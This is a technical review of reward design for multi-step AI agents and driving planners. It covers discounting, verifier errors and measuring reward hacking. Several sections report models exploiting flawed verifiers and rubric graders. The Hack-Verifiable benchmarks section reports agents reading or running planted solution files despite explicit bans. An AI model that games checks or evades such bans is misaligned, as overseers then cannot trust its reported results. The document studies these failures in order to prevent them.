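With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the short plan is worth more than the plan that always works if it succeeds more than 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46% of the time. Training therefore teaches the assistant to take the riskier short plan, although most users would want the reliable one. With γ = 0.99, the short plan would have to succeed more than 86% of the time.

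Discounting can also give valid plans of the same length different totals. Suppose the assistant earns 1 point as it finishes each errand, again with γ = 0.95. If it finishes one errand before starting the next, the points arrive after steps 2, 4 and 6 and are worth 2.45 in total. If it gathers all its information first, which is equally valid, they arrive after steps 4, 5 and 6 and are worth only 2.32.

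GRPO with one score per attempt usually involves no discounting, so designers who want short plans subtract a small amount for each step. This can produce the same gamble. If success earns 1 point and each step subtracts c, the certain 20-step plan has an expected reward of 1 − 20c, and the 5-step plan, which succeeds half the time, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 5c. The gamble therefore has the higher expected reward when c exceeds 1/30. When c exceeds 1/20, doing nothing also scores higher than the certain plan.

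Even a tiny penalty can have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose eight attempts at the errands all succeed, four in six steps and four in seven because they also check the user's calendar for clashes. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the rewards are 0.94 and 0.93, and the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as in a group where half the attempts succeed and half fail. If one of the seven-step attempts had instead failed after six steps, the gap in advantage between six-step and seven-step successes would shrink from 2 to about 0.03. The penalty therefore acts most strongly on tasks that the assistant already completes reliably, and in this example it trains the assistant to skip the calendar check.

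### A length limit taken from the reference plan

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *VIKI-R*, prefer short plans on purpose. They trained vision-language models to plan for teams of simulated robots, using the reward

R = 1 if the plan is feasible and N ≤ N_ref, and 0 otherwise

where N is the length of the plan and N_ref is the length of the reference plan. A program decides whether a plan is feasible by simulating it, much as VAL does, so the reference limits only the length and the robots may take any actions that work.

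The language model GPT-4o wrote the reference plans and revised them until they passed the same check. Passing shows that a plan works, but not that it is the shortest or safest. If the reference for the errands has six steps, an assistant that checks the calendar first needs seven and gets a reward of 0, the same as one that pays the invoice without reading it. The rule rejects a longer but safer plan whenever the reference leaves out the safety step and has no unnecessary step that the agent could drop to make room for it. A simulator in which every action works as described won't reveal this problem, because precautions never change the outcome there.

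Without the limit, a feasible plan would earn 1 at any length, so padding it couldn't raise its score. Kang and colleagues say the limit stops models from inflating their reward with needlessly long plans, but extra steps could help only if a model is uncertain which action is right and tries several in case one works.

They tested the limit on 1,000 difficult tasks. Models trained with it succeeded on 96.0% of tasks in familiar settings and 46.8% in new ones, compared with 8.0% and 7.1% without it. But their measure of success applies the same length limit. Plans from the model trained without the limit were on average about two steps longer than the reference, so many may have worked and still counted as failures. In another comparison in the paper, which seems to remove the same rule, the difference was much smaller on the full tests (95.2% against 92.1% in familiar settings, and 33.3%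 against 29.5% in new ones).

A designer could still favour short plans without penalising precautions. The step limit could allow a few extra steps, or exclude steps that only look things up and count only those that change something.

### Many good trajectories, one recording

These preferences matter a lot in driving, for example. A car approaching a parked van can wait behind it or pass it at various speeds and distances, but the data contain only what one human driver did.

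Imitation treats that recording as the correct plan. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version in which the model proposes several trajectories and training corrects only the one nearest to the recording. The other proposals get no feedback in that scene, whether safe or not, and the model learns nothing about the consequences of its actions.

A recording can also be a poor guide once the situation changes. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) replayed human trajectories in nuPlan, a simulator built from real driving data. The replayed trajectories scored 93.5 out of 100 when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, but only 80.3 when those vehicles reacted to the car. Most of the drop came from collisions, since a replayed trajectory can't adjust to the other vehicles.

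Some designers still compare plans with the recording, but less strictly. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Intend, Reflect, Refine*, reward a plan for ending near the recorded endpoint, using nested boxes about the size and shape of the car. All endpoints between one box and the next get the same reward, so matching the driver's endpoint to the centimetre gains nothing extra. But a plan that waits behind the van still loses these points if the human driver passed it.

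*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each candidate plan by adding weighted logarithms of its similarity to the recorded human drive and its rule-based scores. A likely collision gives a score near zero, whose logarithm is very negative, so good progress can't make up for it as it could in a plain sum. The method then picks its examples of good and bad driving from the quarter of candidates closest to the recording, so a safe plan that looks nothing like the human's is never used as a good example.

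### Adding up hand-made terms

Reinforcement learning in a simulator needs no recorded driving, but the designer has to define good driving. A popular approach adds up several terms, each comparing the car's speed, position or direction with a desired value. Hand-written rules compute the desired values, so the reward contains a small rule-based driver and is higher when the agent drives more like it.

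Jaeger and colleagues studied the reward from Roach, a planner published in 2021, in the driving simulator CARLA. They argue that rewards like this can favour worse states over better ones. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full reward for speed at every step. Some of their cars learned to stay stopped when the light turned green and wait for the next red. If a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 5, a car that never moves earns the speed reward for 30 of every 35 seconds, with less risk of a crash than if it drove on. This habit eventually disappeared in many training runs, but after training the cars still slowed as they approached green lights.

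The built-in driver can also rule out good plans. Roach's training ends an attempt if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from a precomputed lane, even on a road with several lanes. The car therefore has to change lanes at fixed points regardless of traffic, and Jaeger and colleagues found that this often led to collisions.

### CaRL's single reward

Their alternative, CaRL, pays only for progress along the route. The reward at each step is

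r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

- RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step, so a whole route is worth 100 points.
- Each p is a penalty factor between 0 and 1 for a lesser fault. It falls from 1 to 0 as the car goes from the speed limit to 8 km/h above it, for example, and is 0.5 if the car is on course to hit something within a second.
- T is 1 if the car hits something or runs a red light, and 0 otherwise. Those faults also end the attempt, as do leaving the road and a few others.

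A stationary car earns nothing, however comfortable and well positioned it is, and no loop can earn more than 100 points. Speeding doesn't increase the reward either. Where the limit is 30 km/h, driving at 31 km/h brings about 3% more progress per second but cuts the reward for that progress by 12.5%.

The table compares the two rewards at two batch sizes (the number of samples used in each policy update). The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. Each figure is an average of five training runs.

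| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's sum of terms | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL's single reward | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With small batches, the hand-made terms helped because they gave the car more guidance. With large batches, the car trained on them got stuck standing still on many routes, which scored well on position and direction. At each reward's better batch size, CaRL was only 4 points ahead, which is less than the variation between Roach's runs.

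The larger benefit was that training could use big batches from many simulators at once. With 300 million samples, CaRL reached 64 points. Roach scored 22 with its original settings, but it trained on a thirtieth of the data, so the reward explains only part of the gap. A planner that imitates a rule-based driver scored 62. The rule-based driver scored 73, but it had information about the test scenarios that the other planners lacked.

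CaRL's formula has no term for speed of arrival. Jaeger and colleagues leave that to the discount factor, which is 0.99 per step. The car takes ten steps a second in training, so progress made ten seconds from now is worth only 37% as much as progress made now. At CaRL's average speed on a one-kilometre route, driving on without incident is worth about 4.6 points, and waiting ten seconds first reduces that to about 1.7. A risky manoeuvre that avoids the wait would be worth more on average than waiting if its chance of causing a crash were below about 52%. An ordinary discount factor can therefore create a strong preference for haste, although this is only arithmetic and the trained car crashed far less often than Roach did.

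Jaeger and colleagues saw aggressive driving when they moved the method to nuPlan. Each nuPlan scene lasts 15 seconds, and a car that has already finished its route has no more progress to lose by crashing. They fixed this with a bonus for every moment the car survives, worth up to 60 of the 100 available points. With the bonus, CaRL scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic, better than the other purely learned planners they tested but slightly below the best rule-based one.

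Jaeger and colleagues then trained a version that adds up progress, safe distance, speed-limit compliance and comfort in the same 5:5:4:2 ratio as nuPlan's own score. It scored 93.9 and 93.1, ahead of the rule-based planner, though it also trained on twice as much data. A sum can evidently work well when it matches the measure of success. But a car that stands still can collect 11 of the 16 weighted points, which is why early tests of this reward in CARLA went badly. On nuPlan, the car is already moving when each scene starts, so it can't avoid driving. They recommend the summed version only for maximizing the nuPlan score.

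### NAVSIM's score as a reward

By 2026, many researchers were training planners directly on the score from NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded scenes. As *CLOVER* (2026) explains, the first version simulates a four-second plan while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. A controller steers the simulated car along the plan, and the score is

NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

- NC is 0 if the car causes a collision (0.5 if it hits a stationary object) and 1 otherwise.
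- DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise.
- EP measures progress along the route.
- TTC is 1 if the car always keeps a safe time gap to a possible collision.
- C is 1 if acceleration and similar quantities stay within comfort limits.

The first two factors act as gates, and the weights decide between plans that pass them. A plan that makes full progress but jolts the passengers scores 0.83, while a smooth plan that makes half as much progress scores 0.79. Real planners also trade one factor against another. The larger model in *Intend, Reflect, Refine*, trained partly on this score, and an earlier planner called LaST-VLA both scored 91.3 out of 100. The newer model made more progress (88.5 against 86.8) but kept a safe time gap less often (93.7 against 95.6).

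The gates also affect which plans score best. Li and colleagues point out that high-scoring plans tend to lie close to the safety limits, because a plan keeps gaining points for progress until the car crosses a limit and the plan loses all its points. When they asked an early version of their model for higher-scoring plans, it produced plans that scored lower. They improved this partly by giving the model the moments when a plan came close to a collision or left the road, as well as whether it did.

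Comfort has less influence than its weight suggests. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, found that only 0.14% of the plans they evaluated failed the comfort check, so nearly every plan gets the comfort points. GRPO weakens such a term further. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that when GRPO normalises a weighted sum, each term's influence is its weight multiplied by how much it varies within the group. If every attempt passes the comfort check, comfort has no influence. They suggest normalising each term separately. Their method also lets the designer set an acceptable violation rate, such as 1%, and training adjusts the weights until the agent meets it.

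### What the driving score leaves out

Zhu and colleagues looked for changes in driving that barely affect the score. The original score gives no weight to driving in the right direction. They built 42 pairs of plans that matched on everything that counts toward the score, but one plan in each pair included an average of 8.8 metres of driving against traffic. The average difference in score was 0.00002.

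They then compared published planners before and after reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive and NoRD were trained on NAVSIM's score, and Qwen-Drive on a variant that also rewards staying close to the recorded trajectory. Jitter measures how much a plan's direction wobbles. The last two columns come from a harder test on 288 scenes, in which the car replans every half-second. In one version a controller follows each plan, as in NAVSIM, and in the other the car moves exactly as planned.

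| Planner | NAVSIM score | Correct direction | Jitter | Replanning, with controller | Replanning, exact motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
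| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |

Every planner's score rose, but both ReCogDrive models drove in the wrong direction more often and made much shakier plans. Shaky plans barely affect the score because the controller smooths them before the simulator measures anything. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed the plans of another planner, DiffusionDrive v2, they removed at least 70% of the jitter and changed the planner's average score by less than 0.01.

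NAVSIM's second version closes some of these gaps. According to *CLOVER*, it adds gates for driving direction and traffic lights, and further points for lane keeping and comfort. It also waives a penalty if the human driver committed the same violation. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the same plans with the new formula, the smaller ReCogDrive's gain fell from 0.042 to 0.019. The gain disappeared in the second version's full test, which adds synthetic starting positions. But the new formula still measures the car's motion after the controller has smoothed it.

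The last column shows that without the controller, training made three of the four planners worse, and Qwen-Drive left the road in 111 scenes instead of 26. Their gains therefore depended on a particular controller, but this doesn't show that the trained planners would drive worse on a road, because real cars can't follow a plan exactly. NoRD improved both with and without the controller. It started from a much lower score, which left more room for improvement, and it chooses from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human driving, which may also have kept its plans sensible.

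Qwen-Drive's failures came partly from how its plans followed one another. In an earlier run without the controller, 83% of its plans called for slowing down after the first half-second. But in 196 of 287 scenes, every new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had set for the same moment, so the car kept postponing its braking. NAVSIM's original score grades each four-second plan separately, so it doesn't penalize a planner for repeatedly delaying its braking in this way.

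## What training does with errors in the reward

Training on NAVSIM's score made some planners' driving shakier, because jitter barely affects the score. But the household planners that Shi and colleagues trained mostly stopped taking illegal steps, even though their reward gave too much credit to plans containing such steps. The effect of a flaw in the reward therefore depends partly on whether the agent can find it, how reliably exploiting it raises the reward, and how long training lasts.

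### When a proxy is safe to optimise

The reward an agent trains on is a proxy for the true reward, the one its designer would use if it were possible to measure everything that matters. Let J₁(π) be the value of a policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) its value under the true reward. In this notation, Skalse and colleagues' test for a hackable pair is whether there are two policies π and π′, among those being considered, such that

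J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Almost every proxy is hackable once policies can act at random. Suppose the user values having all three errands done at 10, two done at 3 and none done at 0, while the reward is the number of errands finished. Both scales put these outcomes in the same order. But an assistant that always finishes exactly two errands earns an average reward of 2 and is worth 3 to the user, while one that finishes all three half the time and none otherwise earns 1.5 and is worth 5. The reward is hackable because the first assistant earns more of it even though the second is worth more to the user.

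The same thing happens with almost any two rewards. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for every action in every state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. If a policy sometimes tries every action, small changes to it can shift these frequencies in any direction the environment allows. Some small change therefore nearly always raises the policy's value under the first reward and lowers it under the second. The problem remains even among policies that score well on the proxy. Safe proxies can exist for a finite list of policies, such as the cleaning robot's definite sets of rooms, but a language model's probabilities vary continuously, so its possible policies don't form a finite list.

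Nearly every practical reward is hackable in this sense, so the label doesn't help a designer identify the dangerous ones. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that compares the trained agent with a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward when the base policy acts. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy, and the proxy is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this the less strict of the two definitions.

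By the later standard, the exact-match rule for the errands is safe, provided the original assistant sometimes follows the reference order. The highest-scoring assistant always completes the errands, so it can't be worse than the one training started from. A rule that accepts a one-cent payment is hackable, because an assistant that always pays one cent gets full marks. But this definition also has a gap, because an agent that improves, peaks and then declines isn't counted as hacking until it falls below its starting point.

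### Capability and flawed rewards

In 2022, Pan and colleagues published what Skalse and colleagues describe as the first peer-reviewed study devoted to reward hacking. They built nine flawed proxies for the true reward in four simulated multi-step settings (traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and trained agents with neural networks of very different sizes. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and for four of those five it fell abruptly once the network reached a certain size.

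In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a busy highway. The designer wanted short commutes, but the proxy reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their car on the ramp so that the far more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute because the stopped car never reached its destination.

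The kind of flaw seems to have mattered. The true reward fell with only one of the four proxies that measured the right things with the wrong weights, but with three of the four that measured something different and with the one that covered too small an area. These counts are very small, and one of the apparently safe weightings, in Riverraid, also lowered the true reward when training went on for longer. Most of the proxies correlated strongly with the true reward, so a strong correlation measured beforehand did not guarantee that a proxy was safe.

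Later work supports the claim that an agent must be able to produce the behaviour a flawed verifier rewards, but won't necessarily hack just because it can. This is weaker than the claim that more capable agents hack more. Gupta and Joshi cite cases where models were too weak to produce the rewarded behaviour. In one study they surveyed, the language model Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked even after training on examples of hacking, while Qwen models of similar size did.

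### Random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose a verifier makes mistakes at random. It rejects a correct attempt with probability ρ⁻ and accepts a wrong one with probability ρ⁺. A correct attempt then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the average gap between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so its training signal depends on J, the rate at which the verifier accepts valid plans minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. If the verifier rejects 30% of valid plans and accepts 20% of bad ones, J is 0.5 and the signal is half as strong as it would be with a perfect verifier. Training still favours valid plans as long as J is above zero, but at zero the reward carries no information, and below zero it favours bad plans.

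Some models tolerate a lot of this noise. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. When half the rewards were reversed, J was zero and the model learned nothing.

Other models tolerate much less error. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was 0.4. The effect also depends on how the errors are distributed within groups. In another experiment, reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered the score by less than 2 points, while reversing just 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. The way GRPO calculates advantages probably explains the difference. If all eight attempts in a group fail and the verifier wrongly passes one, that attempt gets an advantage of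 about +2.65. If it wrongly passes all eight, every advantage is zero, so the errors do no harm.

J doesn't capture the full effect of reward errors. With J fixed at 0.3, a coding model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 with no errors. More training doesn't always make up for the noise, because a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model pulls the policy back, and with a weaker reward signal the policy settles closer to that copy.

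### Errors the agent can learn to repeat

Random errors average out because nothing the agent does makes them more likely. If a faulty log loses one payment record in ten at random, the agent can't learn to benefit from it. But if a rule wrongly accepts one-cent payments, it does so every time, so the agent can learn to keep making them.

In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Egashira and colleagues planted such triggers in the verifier for simple arithmetic tasks. With a correct verifier, the model answered 85.6% of questions correctly after training. When the verifier also accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect. The damage depended on how much more an answer earned with the trigger than without it,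 multiplied by how often the model used the trigger before training.

Similar things happen with verifiers that nobody has sabotaged. One language model acting as judge tended to approve answers that merely began as if they contained reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". Rule-based checkers are vulnerable too. In a set of logic puzzles, models had to work out a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether they predicted the examples' labels correctly, so some models learned to list the labels one by one. The checker's score and the true score began to diverge after about 250 training steps.

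Repeatable false negatives teach the agent to avoid whatever the verifier wrongly rejects. One model, for example, learned to answer in Chinese when its checker rejected correct answers in English. Similarly, an assistant whose verifier rejects 84 of the 90 valid orders would learn to finish each errand before starting the next. It would learn more slowly and lose some flexibility, but the orders it learns would still be valid.

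### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Three experiments from 2026 tested parts of that conclusion with verifiers that people might use in practice. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained coding models on tests that let some wrong programs through. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade answers to open-ended questions against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria.

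| Study | Reward | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | About 3 tests per program | About 105 different tests per program | Training reward 8.4 points higher than with the larger test suite, held-out score 0.2 points lower |
| Plesner and colleagues | One of 12 language models grades a rubric | Three frontier models grade the same rubrics | Cheap graders' policies 1 to 3 points below the best, on average |
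| Mahmoud and colleagues | A weak or a strong language model grades a rubric | A panel of three frontier models grades the same answers | The weak grader's score kept rising; the panel's rose less, levelled off and began to fall |

Zhang's study is the most carefully controlled of the three. Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses and thresholds, and the two versions differed only in their tests. Each version had five runs of 400 steps on 250 programming tasks. The harm to held-out performance was at most 0.75 points with 95% confidence, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

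These errors were fully persistent, since a weak test passes the same wrong program every time. On tasks that a check before training had marked as leaky, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the larger suite, compared with 2% on other tasks. But that share didn't grow, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. The wrong programs were mostly ordinary mistakes that the untrained model already made. In the largest group of recurring errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed, so the model had no single trick to learn. And when a right and a wrong program in the same GRPO group both passed, they got the same advantage, so training didn't favor the wrong one.

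The rubric graders that Mahmoud and colleagues studied could be fooled in ways that work on almost any question. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, often gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, or covered the right topic without making the required point. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit and measured how often all three panel members rejected that credit. This share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise as the one with 7 billion.

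Cheap graders aren't necessarily weak, so Plesner and colleagues' title doesn't contradict this, although it sounds as if it does. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong grader was one of the 12 in Plesner and colleagues' experiments. Among those 12, the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B cost about 1% as much as the frontier graders and produced policies that averaged 1 point below the best. A weak grader, LFM2 24B, left the smallest model well below its starting score. Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing the results and ran no controlled repeats, so chance could have made the 1-point gap look smaller or larger than it really is.

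Plesner and colleagues also had less opportunity to see exploitation, because their runs lasted about 100 steps. The policy trained with Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader improved on HealthBench, a separate medical test, until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Steps in the two studies aren't strictly comparable, but a run that stops early can miss a later decline. Plesner and colleagues say they did no dedicated test for reward hacking.

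They would also have missed a flaw in the rubric itself, because their reference graders used the same rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues found such a flaw even with the strong grader. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. An end-state check that tests for the booking, the letter and the payment, but not for side effects, has the same imbalance.

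These results are reasonably consistent. Errors do the most damage when one habit triggers them across many tasks and training lasts long enough to strengthen that habit. But all of this evidence comes from tasks where the model gives a single response.

Longer tasks probably make repeatable errors easier to find. Suppose every action has a 0.1% chance of finding an exploit. A group of 16 attempts then has a 9% chance of containing at least one exploit if each attempt has six actions, and an 80% chance if each has 100. A model can come to rely on such a shortcut in a multi-step task, as did the model that learned to give nearly the same answer to every TravelPlanner request, but a single case can't show how common this is.

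### An undertrained agent or a wrong reward

Bad behaviour after training doesn't prove that the reward favours it. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows this on a 5 × 5 grid, small enough to compute the best policy exactly. The agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal eight steps away and loses 0.1 points for each step before that. Falling into a pit ends the attempt and normally subtracts 10 points. The nearest pit is four steps away.

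Jueng replaced the penalty for the pit with a reward of 5 points, and then with one of 20. The agent learned to head for a pit in all 10 runs with each reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, the routes are worth:

- Goal: 0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ 6.38
- Pit with a reward of 5: 0.95³ × 5 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 4.00
- Pit with a reward of 20: 0.95³ × 20 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 16.86

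Jumping into the pit is the best policy once the reward for it exceeds 7.77 points, so an agent that jumps in when the reward is 20 has learned correctly. When the reward is 5, the goal is still worth more, but the agent keeps falling into the nearby pit before it discovers the goal. More exploration could fix this, but it would not change the agent's behavior when the reward is 20. Without discounting, the threshold would be 9.6, so the discount factor alone makes the pit optimal for rewards between 7.77 and 9.6.

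Jueng calls the 5-point case an exploration failure rather than reward hacking, and the best policy under the edited reward does still reach the goal. But the edit caused the failure, because the same learning method finds the goal when pits carry their normal penalty. An error in the reward can therefore harm a real learner even when it would not harm a perfect one.

Nobody can compute the best policy for a language model that uses office software, but a designer can compare the score of a plan known to be good with the score of what the agent does. If the agent's behaviour is worse than the plan but scores higher, the reward is wrong. This happened when a bonus for each completed errand made repeated cancelling and rebooking worth more than the sensible six-step plan. If the good plan scores higher, the agent has more to learn, and changes to exploration or training are worth trying first.

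### A format rule that failed after 2,000 steps

A flaw in the reward can stay hidden for most of a training run. In *R²PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with GRPO on school mathematics problems. Part of the reward checked that each response contained markers around the reasoning and around the answer, but it allowed repeated markers. The program that graded the final test accepted each marker only once. Late in training, the model began to split its reasoning into several marked blocks, which the test did not allow.

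| Training step | Responses with a format error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 2.8% |
| 2,500 | 6.9% |
| 3,000 | 46.6% |

The rule neither rewarded nor penalized the extra markers. They may have spread by chance, because GRPO makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including parts that didn't contribute to its success. This explanation is plausible but untested.

In a second test, the researchers inserted duplicated markers into successful attempts for 10 steps after step 2,000. The error rate then rose from 0.125% to 0.875% over 100 steps. This is weak evidence because the rise amounts to a handful of responses, and the starting rate doesn't match the 2.8% in their other measurements at the same step. The late jump to 46.6% is much stronger evidence. A designer who tested this reward for a few hundred steps would have found almost nothing wrong with it.

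### Measuring exploitation

Errors in the training reward can't be detected from that reward alone, so measuring exploitation requires another source of information. One option is a second verifier that the agent never trains on, such as Zhang's larger test suite or Mahmoud and colleagues' panel. The improvement is probably real if the two scores rise together, but if only the training score rises, the agent is probably exploiting an error in the reward. For the office assistant, the training reward might test the final state while a withheld verifier also checks for unauthorised writes.

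The second verifier can catch the first one's errors only if it doesn't share them. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel missed the flaw in the rubric as long as it used that rubric. The panel's members also did not always agree with human experts, and they may miss the same errors as the grader they were checking.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that needs no second verifier. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and a program compares the probabilities the same model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities should move closer together if training is teaching the model to meet the rubric. Within each run, this measure followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped improving at about the same time. It can suggest when to stop training, but it doesn't identify what the model is exploiting.

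Reading trajectories can reveal errors in the reward. It exposed the TravelPlanner shortcut while the reward was still rising. But careful reading takes a lot of time, and quick reading misleads. Zhang checked whether all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test suite in the main experiment were really wrong. Under the first set of judging rules, 69% counted as wrong. After corrections for faulty tests and similar problems, the share was 48%. Language models can do some of the reading, but not reliably. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, showing a model ten trajectories together raised its score for detecting hacks in coding tasks from 0.45 to 0.63 out of 1. For hacks that exploit the meaning of a task, scores ranged from 0 to 0.4.

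A third approach is to plant a shortcut and record whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated file system to 21 text games. In single-player games it held a hidden solution or source code with a bug, and in two-player games it exposed the opponent's instructions. A program flagged any use of these, so nobody had to interpret the agent's behaviour. The average rate of hacking across 12 models was 17.2%. In a separate test with five models, hacking generally became more common as the games got harder, and forbidding it reduced it but did not eliminate it.

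Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 realistic computing tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They put each task's solution and tests in a folder with a note telling agents not to explore it. With no other warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions cut this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to access solution or test files cut it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general instruction, and was still 16.3% under an explicit ban on reading the folder. In one run under the same ban, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it could run the files as long as it didn't read them.

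These rates are lower bounds on hacking because the program detects only the planted shortcuts. The flagged runs also differ in how dishonest they were. In one flagged run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests but disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them.

A model's cheating rate also varies between benchmarks. Four of the same models exploited contradictory tests in 78% to 100% of tasks on another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, but cheated in at most 2% of tasks on a third, EvilGenie. All these figures describe finished models. To learn what behavior a particular reward produces, a designer would have to plant shortcuts in the training tasks and measure how often successive versions of the agent take them.

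### Whether hacking spreads to other behaviour

Zhang cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that a model that learns to exploit its reward can become misaligned more broadly. Zhang attributes this to the model's behaviour resembling cheating, unlike an honest bug that slips past a weak test. Zhang's experiment didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, an assistant that learns to pay one cent because the check accepts it is more worrying than one whose mistakes occasionally go unnoticed.

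Hacking can also pass from one model to another through training examples. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, six models first learned to imitate recorded solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Of eight models that skipped the imitation stage, two also learned to hack, but their true performance only levelled off.

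Better rewards don't necessarily erase what a model has learned. When Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty verifier with a perfect one at every second step, accuracy no longer collapsed, but the model kept producing the trigger.

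## Testing and repairing a reward

A designer can find many of the flaws described so far, such as a rule that accepts a one-cent payment, by scoring a few well-chosen plans and comparing the scores with what they should be. This is much faster than discovering the flaws by training an agent. Such tests range from a few minutes' work to a long automated search. It makes sense to run the quick ones first, because a reward that fails them isn't ready for the longer ones.

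### Agents that don't try

The easiest test is to score an agent that makes no attempt at the task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran this test on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that compares final databases. Their agent, which immediately returned an empty response, passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o that did attempt the airline tasks passed 35% of them.

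The empty response passes some tasks because they are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, see that the rules forbid a refund and refuse. This leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing ends with the correct database too.

Another trivial agent printed all the data it could. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks because τ-bench checks some replies by searching for a required piece of text, which the printed data included.

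In training, this flaw could teach an agent not to look anything up. Suppose a GRPO group contains eight attempts at an impossible refund. Four stop at once and pass. The other four look up the booking, but two of them then wrongly pay the refund and fail. Each pass has an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73, so the attempts that stopped at once average +0.58, while those that looked up the booking average −0.58. A better fix would be to require something that only a proper refusal contains, such as a lookup of the booking and a message that gives the reason. Deleting the impossible tasks would be a poor fix because the agent has to learn to refuse.

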